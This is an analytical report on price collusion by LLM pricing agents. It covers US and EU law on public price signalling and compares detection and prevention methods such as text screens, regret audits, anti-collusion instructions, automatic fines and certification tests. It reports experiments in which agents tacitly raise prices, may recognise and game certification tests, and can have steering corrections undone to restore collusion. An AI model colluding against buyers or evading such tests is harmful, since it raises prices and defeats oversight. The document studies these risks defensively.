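Among agents without an instruction against collusion, hiding rivals' prices lowered the average price by 6 to 12 percent in the comparisons with repeated runs. None of those pairs reached the competitive price. Replacing the table with a summary lowered the average price by about 10 percent, and doing both lowered it by 16 percent. The full package, with probabilities and a decision every 50 rounds, lowered it by 20 percent, while reaching the competitive price would have taken a 23 percent drop. All of these comparisons involve two sellers. The only test with three sellers is the single run in the last row, where prices were already close to competitive.

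Lower prices sometimes raised the sellers' profits. The GPT-5 mini agents had been charging more than the monopoly price, and hiding one seller's view brought them closer to it. Assuming both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index rose from about 0.14 to 0.83, and the sellers earned much more even though buyers paid 10 percent less.

Hiding prices worked in the two-seller market, which is somewhat surprising because sales there follow exactly from the two prices, with no random variation. A seller that knew the demand formula could calculate its rival's price from its own price and sales. The agents didn't know the formula and apparently didn't work it out. More capable models might estimate it from their own records and recover the hidden prices. In a real market, this would be harder because sales also vary for reasons unrelated to rivals.

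## How competition law treats coordination in public

An authority could punish sellers for coordinating instead of hiding rivals' prices. Its power to do so depends mostly on how the sellers arrived at their prices, because collusion rules in both the United States and the European Union ban certain ways of coordinating but not high prices as such.

### What counts as an agreement in the United States

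Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read these words as requiring an agreement, so sellers that each decide independently to charge a high price don't break section 1. Cartels rarely leave a written contract, so many cases depend on whether a court may infer an agreement from the sellers' behaviour.

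In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked film distributors for newly released films. All of them refused and kept those films for downtown cinemas. Each distributor had its own reason to prefer downtown, where the audience was larger. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Court held that parallel behaviour can be evidence of an agreement but doesn't prove one.

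*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied this reasoning to the start of a lawsuit. Customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court saw obvious reasons for each company to do both without an agreement, and held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that the companies made one. This is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs because they usually can't demand a company's internal documents until their complaint passes this test.

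Page's *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* identifies four kinds of parallel conduct in the *Twombly* judgment. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of conduct | Example with petrol stations | Agreement under section 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each raises its price because oil costs more, whatever the others do | No |
| Interdependent | Each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to do so | No |
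| Tacit agreement | They tell each other what they intend, promise nothing, and then act on it | Yes |
| Express agreement | They promise each other to charge the same price | Yes |

Tacit collusion belongs in the second row, so it is lawful under section 1 however much it raises prices. Tacit agreement, in the third row, is a separate category despite the similar name, and judges disagree about whether it exists. One federal judge wrote in 2010 that the Supreme Court had mentioned tacit agreements by mistake. Page thinks the category is necessary and gives the example of *United States v. Foley* (1979), in which estate agents met privately, discussed the need for higher commissions, and each indicated an intention to raise them. They never exchanged promises, but an appeals court upheld their criminal convictions.

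Courts look for "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond parallel conduct that supports an inference of agreement. A federal appeals court listed three in 2004: a motive to fix prices, conduct against a seller's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as secret meetings. The first two do little to separate agreement from tacit collusion. In Lee's four-seller market, both would be present even if the sellers had never communicated, because every seller has a motive to keep prices high, and raising its price alone is against its interest unless it expects the others to follow. Some courts therefore give the most weight to evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

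A pattern can also be too intricate for sellers to have reached it silently. In a 1998 case about chemicals sold to cities, the same suppliers won the same contracts year after year while prices rose. The appeals court accepted that price leadership could explain the high prices, but thought it extremely unlikely that the suppliers could also have kept their customers so consistently without communicating.

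### Turner and Posner on tacit collusion

The rule that tacit collusion is lawful owes much to Donald Turner, a law professor who defended it in 1962. Turner argued that a seller with few rivals cannot sensibly set a price without considering how they will respond. A court that declared this illegal would have to order the seller to ignore its rivals. An appeals court made the same point in 1988, asking how anyone could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

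Richard Posner, later a federal judge, argued in 1969 that tacit collusion is a kind of agreement. Harrington quotes Posner's analogy of a newspaper advertisement that promises $10 for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog can claim the money without accepting the offer in words. In Posner's view, a seller that restricts its output likewise makes its rivals an offer, and they accept it by restricting theirs.

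Posner's position had some support in older cases. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a conspiracy verdict against the tobacco companies. As Page reads the case, the only evidence was identical price changes that costs and demand could not explain. Courts today would probably call such pricing interdependence.

Posner conceded in 2014 that Turner's doubts about a remedy had more force than he had recognised. He was reviewing a book by Louis Kaplow, who argues that some tacit collusion should be illegal. A year later, in a case about the price of text messages, Posner wrote for an appeals court that antitrust law prohibits express collusion but not tacit collusion.

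This concession is about what a court could order, so it leaves open whether tacit collusion resembles a contract. Turner's objection also applies less strongly to software than to people. A manager can hardly avoid noticing the petrol price across the road, but a pricing agent can run without rivals' prices, as Bichler and colleagues' agents did. A court could order sellers to withhold those prices from their agents.

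### Public statements in American courts

Page finds that courts are more likely to infer an agreement from private communications than from public ones, and from communications about the future than from ones about the present. Privately discussing next month's prices therefore carries the most legal risk for sellers, and posting today's price carries the least. Public statements about future conduct fall in between, and courts have treated them inconsistently.

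*Petroleum Products* (1990) is the most favourable of these cases for plaintiffs. Several states accused oil companies of conspiring to raise petrol prices. The companies had publicly announced the wholesale prices they charged dealers and the withdrawal of discounts, and prices had repeatedly risen in parallel after price wars. A trial judge dismissed the states' claims, but an appeals court revived them. Dealers could learn their prices directly from their own supplier, so publication did little for them, but it let every rival see what the supplier was doing. The court thought a jury could infer an agreement from the announcements combined with the parallel increases. In a passage that Harrington quotes, it said that publishing information in a press release does not make exchanging it lawful. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find that the companies had colluded.

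### An invitation that nobody has to accept

In the Valassis case, the FTC did not need to prove an agreement. Valassis and News America were the only two suppliers of coupon booklets for newspapers. Valassis raised its price in June 2001, lost customers because News America did not follow, and reversed the increase in February 2002. A price war then cut the price from $6 per page per thousand booklets to below $5.

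On an earnings call in July 2004, Valassis's chief executive told analysts that the company would return to a price of $6 and give up its aim of winning half the market. It would defend its existing customers at whatever price was necessary. If News America kept pursuing those customers, Valassis would return to its previous strategy. Valassis expected to see evidence of News America's intentions "in short order". The statement contained a price, a division of the market and a punishment, which is almost all of the if–then contract that Harrington describes.

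There was no evidence that News America accepted Valassis's invitation to collude, so section 1 did not apply. The FTC relied instead on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and covers invitations to collude even if nobody accepts them. It argued that Valassis had told analysts things that companies do not normally disclose to investors, and had done so only because its sole competitor would be listening. In 2006 Valassis agreed to an order not to repeat the conduct.

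The FTC brought a similar case in 2010 against U-Haul, the truck rental company. Its chairman had said on an earnings call that the company was trying to act as a price leader and would respond if it began to lose market share. He also said that competitors struggled to work out U-Haul's strategy from its prices, because it set a separate price for every combination of origin and destination. Public statements are probably most useful to sellers in markets like this one, where posted prices are too complicated to interpret.

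Neither company paid a penalty to the FTC. Harrington considers these orders too weak to deter anyone, since the worst likely outcome is a promise not to do it again. He suggests using section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers attempts to monopolise a market. In 1984 an appeals court applied it to a case in which the head of American Airlines had privately proposed to the head of Braniff that they both raise fares. No one seems to have used it against a public statement.

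### The baggage fee and the limits of section 1

Passengers sued over AirTran's statement that it would prefer to follow Delta in charging for a first checked bag. Their evidence was unusually good because Delta's own documents showed how the statement had changed Delta's forecast. Later events were also consistent with an agreement. Delta announced a $15 fee on November 5, 2008, and a week later AirTran announced the same fee with the same starting date.

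A trial court refused to dismiss the case against Delta and AirTran in 2010 but ruled for them without a trial in 2017. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The courts accepted that collusion was plausible but thought the evidence was also consistent with the airlines deciding independently. Harrington disagrees with the result. The documents show that AirTran's statements influenced Delta, but the courts' standard requires more than influence, because a rival's lawful press release can also influence a decision.

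Valassis and AirTran both said on earnings calls that what they did would depend on a rival. Valassis had to accept an order although its rival apparently never responded, while AirTran won even though Delta made the move that AirTran had said it would follow. The outcomes differed mainly because the law required the FTC to show only an invitation to collude, but required the passengers who sued AirTran to show an agreement.

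Other private suits have ended in settlements, which leave the legal question open. Steel producers paid $193.9 million after their executives called for "discipline" on supply. The executives made many of these remarks at industry meetings, in front of rival chief executives, and the judge distinguished them from press releases. American Airlines paid $45 million and Southwest paid $15 million in a case about similar calls to limit the number of seats. The Department of Justice had also investigated the airlines, but it closed its inquiry in January 2017. Harrington thinks the department is reluctant to bring a case without evidence of private communication.

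### Petrol prices on an island

In *White v. R.M. Packer* (2011), drivers on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, accused petrol stations of fixing prices. The stations argued that they could engage in "cooperative pricing" without secret meetings because they were few, isolated and able to see each other's prices. Their lawyers asked whether the drivers would prefer stations not to post their prices.

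An appeals court ruled for the stations, whose defense had in effect described tacit collusion. The court insisted that tacit agreements are illegal but found no evidence of anything beyond lawful interdependence.

According to Page, courts protect posted prices because buyers need them to decide where to buy, and because a court that punished sellers for responding to rivals' posted prices would end up regulating prices. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave another reason for caution when it compared coordination through price signals to a difficult "minuet". Justice Stevens replied that partners who had danced together for 40 or 50 years would know what to expect of each other. Later evidence favours Stevens, at least for small groups of sellers. Petrol companies in Perth learned to coordinate their prices in about three years, and some pairs of LLM pricing agents kept prices near the monopoly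 level within 300 rounds.

### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. It also bans concerted practices, a looser form of coordination that the EU's Court of Justice defined in a 1972 case about dye makers.

Later judgments explained that every company must decide its own policy independently. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, or to what it expects them to do. But it may not have any direct or indirect contact with them that has the aim or effect of influencing their conduct or revealing its own plans.

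A concerted practice requires contact between companies, followed by conduct on the market that results from the contact. If a company receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market, the Court presumes that it took them into account unless it can show otherwise, so the authority doesn't have to begin by proving that the contact led to the conduct. In 2009 the Court held that one meeting between Dutch mobile phone operators could be enough.

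The EU concept of a concerted practice covers more than an agreement does under American law, because a company can take part in one by revealing its plans to a competitor without receiving a promise in return. Ordinary tacit collusion is still lawful, since companies may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct, including by matching a visible price. Cases are harder to judge when a company reveals its plans to everyone at once.

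### Wood pulp and container shipping

The *Wood Pulp* case concerned producers in several countries that sold pulp to European paper makers. Each announced its price for the coming quarter, often around the same time as the others and at a similar level. In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided that the producers had coordinated their prices and fined most of them.

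The Court of Justice annulled most of that decision in 1993. It held that announcing prices to customers did not by itself break the law, because a producer announcing its prices could not be sure what the others would do. The Court also held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Experts it had appointed found other explanations. Paper makers wanted to know their costs in advance and had asked for the announcements. Buyers passed one supplier's prices on to another, some agents worked for several producers, and the trade press reported the figures, so news spread quickly without secret contact.

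The Court's first argument is economically weak because an announcement can greatly reduce uncertainty without removing it, as AirTran's did for Delta. The Court's findings about customers are more convincing. The announced price was a ceiling for the quarter, so a paper maker could plan around it and negotiate a lower price.

Container shipping companies also announced future prices, but in a form less useful to customers. From 2009 they published "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead and several times a year. Each announcement gave the date and the increase per container, but not the full price. The companies could later postpone, reduce or drop the increase.

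The Commission was concerned that customers learned little from these figures, while the shipping lines could use them to test each other's intentions at little risk. It closed the case in July 2016 by making promises from 14 companies legally binding, without deciding whether they had broken the law. For three years, the companies had to follow these rules:

- They could no longer publish an increase without the price. An announcement had to include at least the five main parts of the total price, such as the base rate and the fuel charge.
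- The announced price became a maximum for its period of validity, though companies could charge less.
- They could announce a price no more than 31 days before it took effect, since most customers did not start booking in large numbers earlier than that.

These terms made the shipping announcements more like the pulp announcements. Rivals could still see future prices, but the announcements were no longer vague, and companies could no longer charge more than they had announced. Patient sellers might still be able to coordinate, because a company bound only by a maximum price can withdraw an increase that its rivals have not matched. The remedy mainly ensured that the announcements were useful to customers.

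### The Dutch mobile operators

The Dutch competition authority was concerned about statements that companies made before they had decided what to do. In May 2009 an executive of KPN, the largest mobile operator in the Netherlands, told a trade magazine that operators had spent too much winning customers from each other. The executive said KPN was happy with its share of about 50 percent and would carefully start to raise prices. If the market punished it and its share came under great pressure, KPN would "have to make other plans".

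T-Mobile's managers discussed the interview and described KPN's plan in an internal email as a "dilemma", given their own ambition to grow. Harrington reasons that it was a dilemma only if T-Mobile understood that KPN would keep its prices high for as long as T-Mobile held back. If KPN had simply been about to become more expensive, T-Mobile could have welcomed the chance to take its customers. The email is therefore evidence that T-Mobile understood KPN's invitation, but not that it accepted.

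KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone settled the matter in 2014. Their senior managers promised not to speak publicly about future prices or terms that would leave consumers worse off until the company had made a final decision and put it in writing. An operator can still announce a price rise it has decided on, but it can no longer suggest one publicly to see how its rivals react. The rule is easy to check because it depends on whether the written decision existed before the statement. A company could get around it by signing a decision and reversing it a week later, so the rule works best against a single attempt to test rivals' reactions.

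### Michelin and the earnings calls

The European Commission has since opened a much larger case about public statements. In January 2024 it searched the offices of Michelin and several other tyre makers, which it suspected of coordinating the prices of replacement tyres, partly through earnings calls. It had selected those calls with text-screening software. The suspicion is not limited to public statements, since in June 2024 the Commission also searched a consultancy that it said may have facilitated or instigated the coordination (European Commission, *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation*, 2024).

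On July 9, 2025, the EU's General Court ruled on Michelin's challenge to the decision that had authorised the search of its offices. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports that the statements at issue included "we want to send a signal" and "we have a plan to". Michelin replied that such remarks were common in its industry and others, that its managers had made them in answer to analysts' questions, and that a listed company has a duty to inform investors.

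The court accepted that all of this might be true and still upheld most of the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, the Commission needs "sufficiently serious" indications of an infringement before it can order an inspection. Those indications don't have to prove the infringement, and they can have an innocent explanation as long as the Commission's reading is plausible.

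The court annulled the Commission's decision for the period before January 16, 2019. The Commission had used later earnings calls to support its suspicion about that period, but it had also screened the earlier calls and found nothing relevant. As a result of the annulment, the Commission cannot use seized evidence relating to that period, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025).

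Under the judgment, the Commission does not need much evidence to justify a search, but proving an infringement will be harder. Ashurst's *General Court* points out that Michelin's innocent explanations will become relevant if the Commission tries to fine the companies. *Wood Pulp* would then help the tyre makers if the Commission relied mainly on parallel prices. It would help them less if the Commission's searches found emails like T-Mobile's, which show how a competitor understood a public remark.

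The investigation was still open in July 2025, when Michelin said it would continue to defend its rights. As of late 2026, there seem to be no public reports of formal charges, a fine or a decision to close the case. EUbusiness' *EU raids tyre firms suspected of price fixing* notes that the Commission has no legal deadline.

Companies have some guidance in the meantime. Ashurst quotes Maria Jaspers, the Commission's head of cartel enforcement, on the kinds of statement that could lead the Commission to act if companies repeat them. Examples include saying that the industry needs "capacity discipline" or that the company intends "to follow the market leader on prices". With the first, a company tells rivals what they should do, and with the second, it tells them how it will respond, so the statements match two of Harrington's three classes of announcement.

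### Four features that attract legal action

No court made a final ruling in any of these disputes that public statements had created an illegal agreement or concerted practice. The authorities mostly obtained promises, and private plaintiffs mostly settled or lost. The cases are therefore better evidence of what makes a public signal legally risky than of what makes it illegal.

| Case | Use to customers | Conditional on rivals | Easy to withdraw | How often | Outcome |
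|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Petroleum Products* | Little | Not in words | Not central to the ruling | Repeatedly | Court let the case continue |
| *Wood Pulp* | High | No | No, the price was a ceiling | Every quarter | Producers mostly won |
| Valassis | Little | Yes | Yes | One call | Order, no penalty |
| Delta and AirTran | Little | Yes | Yes | A few calls | Airlines won |
| Dutch operators | Little | Yes | Yes | An interview in a trade magazine | Binding promises |
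| Container shipping | Little | Not in words | Yes | Several times a year | Binding promises |
| *White v. R.M. Packer* | High | No | Only by changing the actual price | Continuously | Stations won |

The outcomes of these cases correspond most closely to how useful the information was to customers. The sellers won both cases in which customers clearly needed it. Authorities or courts took action in four of the other five. In the fifth, AirTran and Delta avoided liability mainly because the passengers had to prove an agreement.

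A conditional statement is the strongest evidence of what the speaker wanted, because customers rarely need to know what a seller will do if its rival raises prices. But a seller can send much the same signal without one. The shipping lines never mentioned their rivals, but they could announce an increase and drop it if nobody followed. The American airlines had used their fare database this way before the 1992–94 settlements.

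Repetition is the least important factor on its own. Pulp producers and petrol stations constantly repeated their signals and still won their cases. Repetition strengthens the case for collusion when a signal is already suspicious, because repeated proposals and withdrawals look more like bargaining than a single change of plan does.

### A bare posted price

A posted price easily passes the test of usefulness, because buyers can't buy without it. It also contains no explicit condition, though rivals may learn from a seller's past behaviour that it will raise its price on Wednesday and reverse the increase if they don't follow. Posner's original theory would have treated that behaviour as an offer, but current American law doesn't.

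A posted price can come closest to an announcement in how easily it can be revoked. A seller can withdraw it at any time, but must honour it for anyone who buys in the meantime. How much this obligation matters depends on how many buyers see the price. BP's Wednesday increases in Perth applied to real customers for a whole day. An online seller might instead raise its price for one hour at night, when it makes a thousandth of its weekly sales. It would risk at most about a thousandth of its weekly profit, so the increase would cost almost as little as a press release, and it would be of almost no use to customers.

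Courts have not settled when a public price change counts as unlawful signaling. The closest precedent is probably the airline settlement, which banned airlines from filing fares that nobody would buy and that served only to send a message. A price increase in the middle of the night is harder to classify, because a few people may buy at that price and the seller might be testing demand.

American courts normally treat even a series of identical price increases as interdependence rather than agreement. A complicated pattern may suggest that sellers also communicated in secret. If LLM pricing agents can see only prices, their logs could help rule this out.

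A price can also contain a message. Page expects a court would treat an easily decoded offer to rivals, published alongside a price, like a private communication. This would cover the market codes that bidders hid in the last digits of their bids in the American spectrum auctions. A German spectrum auction for ten blocks is harder to judge because the bidder added no code. It bid 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 18.18 million on blocks 6 to 10. Under the rules, any new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher, and 18.18 million plus 10 percent is almost exactly 20 million. The other bidder offered 20 million for blocks 6 to 10 and left the rest alone, and the auction ended. The first bidder's bids were both real offers to buy, but it also seems to have used the odd number to propose an equal split at the same price.

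Harrington sees one practical difference between public announcements and price signals. An announcement is a separate act, so a court can ban it without affecting the seller's prices. Turner's objection applies to a ban on following a rival's price, because the court would have to tell the seller what to charge instead. It applies less to some of the ways sellers lead price increases. A court could describe and forbid a one-hour increase at night, or an increase at a dozen petrol stations the day before the rest, without setting anyone's price.

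## Detecting and preventing collusion by pricing agents

A court can forbid a one-hour price rise at night only if someone has noticed it. Authorities and researchers have proposed several ways to detect or prevent coordination between sellers. These methods differ in what they examine, which affects whether they can catch agents that coordinate through prices alone.

| Measure | What it examines | Could it work when agents only post prices? | Evidence so far |
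|---|---|---|---|
| Text screening | Public statements | No | Real companies |
| Price and margin screens | Prices over time, sometimes costs | Sometimes | Real cartels |
| Regret audit | What a seller could have earned at other prices | Yes, if collusion is strong | Mostly theory |
| Instruction not to collude | Nothing, since it relies on the agent | Yes, with some models | Experiments with LLMs |
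| Automatic fines | Market outcomes in every round | Yes | Experiments with LLMs |
| Certification | Behaviour in test markets | Yes | A proposal |
| Marketplace rules that favour price cuts | Current and past prices | Yes | Theory and simulations with older programs |

### Searching what companies say

In *Public Communication and Collusion*, Duso, Harrington and colleagues (2025) searched 366,937 transcripts of earnings calls that nearly 15,000 companies held between 2004 and 2022. Their early results informed the European Commission before it searched the tyre makers, and the EU's General Court has largely upheld those searches. One of the four researchers works for the Commission's cartel directorate and on the tyre case, so the study is not an independent assessment of the method.

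The search works as follows:

1. **Build two lists of word pairs.** Words about strategy, such as "price" or "capacity", and words about competition, such as "competitor" or "industry", are each combined with words for intentions, actions or market conditions. This gives 108 strategy pairs, such as "price increase", and 503 competition pairs, such as "industry should".
2. **Count the pairs in each call.** The average call contains 1.45 strategy pairs and 0.58 competition pairs.
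3. **Find each company's competitors.** The study uses a commercial database, which lists a median of 12 per company. Some matches are poor: Volkswagen's competitors include Uber and Shell.
4. **Add four numbers for each quarter.** These are the company's own two counts and the average counts for its competitors.
5. **Read the calls that stand out,** especially if several competitors score highly at the same time and over several quarters.

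Suppose a company uses six strategy pairs and two competition pairs in a quarter, while its competitors average four and one. Its index is 6 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 13. An average company with average competitors would score about 4.

The search drew attention to Assa Abloy and Allegion, which make locks and door hardware. On April 26, 2018, Assa Abloy told analysts that competitors had also announced price increases, and later that day Allegion described itself as a price leader. In May, Allegion said of its own increase that there was "no reason that my competitors won't move and should move". Duso and colleagues don't accuse either company of collusion, and rising material costs gave both an ordinary reason to raise prices.

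Counting word pairs is crude. "We will reduce capacity" and "we will not reduce capacity" score the same, and "price increase" may refer to the price of raw materials. Duso and colleagues accept that the search will miss a lot of collusion, because an authority with few staff needs a small number of strong leads. They do not test the search on known cartels, so its error rates are unknown.

If four LLM pricing agents raised their prices from 1.33 to 2.05 without sending a message, the index would be zero because there would be no words to count. The method also depends on earnings calls, which most small marketplace sellers don't hold. It could be adapted to agents that publish announcements, but an agent could easily use words that aren't on the list.

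### Looking for collusion in prices

Competition authorities have more experience with screens that look for suspicious prices or bids. A typical warning sign is that prices rise and vary less without a similar change in costs or demand. Duso and colleagues report that Brazil's authority developed a screening programme around 2014 and then discovered a petrol cartel, and that screening also helped to uncover a cement cartel in South Africa and a bidding ring for school cleaning in Italy.

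In those cases, the screen gave investigators a reason to look for evidence of an agreement. If pricing agents have coordinated only through prices, such evidence may not exist.

Stable prices are also a poor sign of collusion among LLM agents. In Lee's experiment, prices settled in most of the DeepSeek markets as well as in the far more collusive Claude markets. They never settled in the GPT markets, which had the highest prices. A screen for low price variation would therefore flag some nearly competitive markets and miss the most expensive ones. A screen for sudden price increases would miss agents that charge high prices from the first day, as Cahyono's did.

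A margin screen compares prices with costs, so rising costs can't cause a false alarm. But normal margins differ between markets. In the demand model Lee used, the competitive margin is 0.47 with two sellers and 0.33 with four, so a margin that is normal for two sellers would look suspicious for four. The study of German petrol stations avoided this problem by comparing similar stations with and without pricing software. An authority could do the same if sellers had to disclose when they started using a pricing agent.

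### Comparing a seller's price with its alternatives

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a more direct test in 2024. An auditor takes the rivals' prices as given and calculates how much more the seller could have earned by charging something else. This shortfall is called regret:

regret = profit at the best alternative price − actual profit

The next table applies it to the four-seller market.

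| Price charged by all four | Actual profit | Best profit from switching alone | Regret | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.0815 | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.143 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.51 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.154 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.40 |

Regret at a price of 2.05 is 0.154, which is what a cheater would gain in one round. Colluding sellers pass up this gain, which isn't available to competitive sellers. The audit therefore doesn't require messages or evidence of intent. Hartline and colleagues make the comparison separately for each price the seller has used.

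The auditor has to know what the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller's records can show this if the seller sometimes tries different prices, but Lee's Claude sellers soon almost stopped experimenting. A 2025 refinement by Hartline, Wang and Zhang uses the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that never experiments would struggle to pass the audit.

Moderate collusion could still pass the audit. At a price of 1.60, sellers capture half the gain from collusion, but their regret is about a seventh of what it is at 2.05. An auditor has to allow some regret, since honest sellers also make mistakes. If the limit were 0.02 per round, four sellers charging 1.55 would pass while capturing 42 percent of the gain from collusion.

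Sellers could also exaggerate their costs, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. In the four-seller market, a price of 2.05 would be competitive if each unit cost about 1.75 instead of 1.00. To justify a price of 1.60, sellers would only have to claim a cost of about 1.27. An auditor therefore needs independent cost data, which must be fairly precise if the auditor is to catch moderate collusion.

Sellers that are not colluding can also fail the audit. The Gemini agents that stayed at 3.00 in four of Lee's markets would have had more than three times the regret of a perfect cartel, although they were pricing badly rather than colluding. Correcting either problem would benefit buyers, but a regulator that treated every failure as collusion would misjudge these agents.

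### Telling agents not to collude

A seller could also tell its agent not to collude, which costs almost nothing. Experiments with this instruction have produced conflicting results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested it with GPT-5 mini, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested it with GPT-5.4 and a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All the experiments used the same two-seller market, with a cost of 1.00 and a competitive price of 1.47. The index for GPT-5 mini assumes that both sellers charged the average price.

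| Model | Runs of each | Price without instruction | Price with instruction | Index without | Index with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 2.31 | 1.04 | 0.14 | −1.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 20 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The GPT-5 mini agents priced far below the competitive level, as they had when told to care only about immediate profit. Each earned about 90 percent less than under ordinary competition. This model seems to treat competing as pricing near cost. Buyers would like the low prices, but a firm that lost that much profit would soon delete the instruction.

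The small DeepSeek model did the opposite. Its average price rose to nearly the monopoly level, yet its profit fell. Two sellers that both charged a steady 1.90 would have an index of almost 1, so these agents must have set erratic or mismatched prices. Adding a description of how cartels work raised the average price further, to 2.07. The certification paper concludes that the extra text made the model less rational. The ranges around these averages are wide, but there is no sign that the instruction helped buyers.

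GPT-5.4 followed the same wording almost perfectly, which suggests that a more capable model can understand what the instruction requires. The design may also have helped, because every run began with an example round in which both prices were within 0.05 of the competitive price, so an agent could avoid collusion by keeping its price there. Starting the agents at 1.90 and seeing whether they lowered their prices would be a harder test.

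*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a written ban in a different kind of market. Two sellers each chose how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good depended on total output. Sellers can collude in this market by dividing it, each concentrating on a different good. The study scored every run from 0 (no more division than under competition) to 4 (severe division). It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

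| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Sellers' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made almost no difference overall. GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, although in the other study its prices collapsed when it was told not to collude. With only 15 runs of each, the rise may be partly chance, but the ban clearly did not have the same dramatic effect.

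The type of market is a likely reason for the difference. An agent that sets a price can obey a ban on collusion by charging less. An agent that chooses quantities of two goods has no equally obvious way to comply. It might produce more of the good it makes cheaply. That would lower the good's price but count as greater specialisation. The two studies therefore measure different things, and a ban could benefit buyers without improving the score.

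### Monitoring and automatic fines

The third condition in that experiment added enforcement. A program checked the sellers' public output figures every round for four warning signs: sellers changed their output in the same direction at the same time, their outputs stayed unusually similar, one seller dominated a good, and a seller concentrated on one good. The program first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Sellers whose behaviour improved could earn credits that reduced their fines.

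According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, deterring collusion requires that the chance of a penalty times its size be at least as large as the gain from collusion, so fines must be very large when detection is weak. In the four-seller pricing market, colluding at a price of 2.05 brings each seller an extra 0.120 per round. If the program caught collusion half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 0.24, which is more than a seller's whole profit for the round.

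Enforcement reduced the score for all six combinations of models. But the threat alone was not enough. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. Each round, the sellers also received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover. Testing a written ban with equally specific feedback but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

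The warning signs and the score both measure how far sellers specialise and how concentrated each market is, so agents could learn to keep those figures low while restricting output in another way. The main results do not include the prices buyers paid. Lower profits could reflect more competition, but fines also reduce profits.

Fines achieved little in the certification paper's own test. A second copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a "warden" that could fine the two sellers. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, and with three sellers it rose. The warden had instructions to fine as little as possible, and its fines took about 4 percent of the two sellers' profit. At the index they reached, about 17 percent of their profit came from collusion, so colluding still left them better off. *Institutional AI* used fixed, published rules and fines roughly 8 to 24 times as large relative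 to profit, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

A real marketplace would also have to set the thresholds without knowing the competitive outcome. *Institutional AI* could calculate that outcome from the market's formula and adjust the rules in pilot runs. If a marketplace set the thresholds too low, it would fine honest sellers for reacting to the same rise in costs.

### Testing agents before they set prices

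*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that an agent should have to pass a test before it sets real prices. The test would measure the agent's behaviour, since agents' written reasoning has not proved a sufficient sign of collusion by itself, as Lee and Park also found. The paper sets out four principles:

- **Secret tests.** The test markets should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
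- **Competitive prices as well as profits.** The DeepSeek agents that read about cartels had an index of only 0.01 while charging 2.07. A test of profit alone would have passed them.
- **Varied opponents.** The agent should face copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- **A fixed set-up.** New instructions, further training or changes inside the model would cancel the certificate.

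Lee's results support requiring tests against varied opponents. DeepSeek sellers captured far more of the collusive profit in a market with Gemini than among themselves, so a test against copies alone would have missed most of the problem. No test can cover every combination of models, instructions and markets, though. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, a few words in the instructions changed prices considerably, which suggests that the parts of the set-up a test holds fixed matter just as much as the opponents.

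An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently in it. The certification paper compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. The paper suggests examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. An authority could also compare the certified agent's real prices with its test results, although it would not know the competitive price in a real market.

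The paper also describes a possible way to make agents pass. It compared the small DeepSeek model's internal activity in 50 moments that led to higher profits with its activity in 50 that led to lower ones. Shifting the model towards the low-profit pattern while it reasoned lowered the average price to 1.49 and the index to 0.01. The method also worked on most of the other models tested.

The same technique can increase collusion. Shifting the model in the opposite direction raised the index to 0.78, so a seller with access to the model could undo the correction after certification. The correction also works less well when only some sellers use it. In markets with three sellers, adjusting only one seller's model had no statistically significant effect.

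### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

A marketplace can make collusion less attractive without first proving that it exists. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites work by Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023), who show that a platform can destabilise collusion by directing buyers to cheaper sellers. The platform already sees every price and decides which offers to display.

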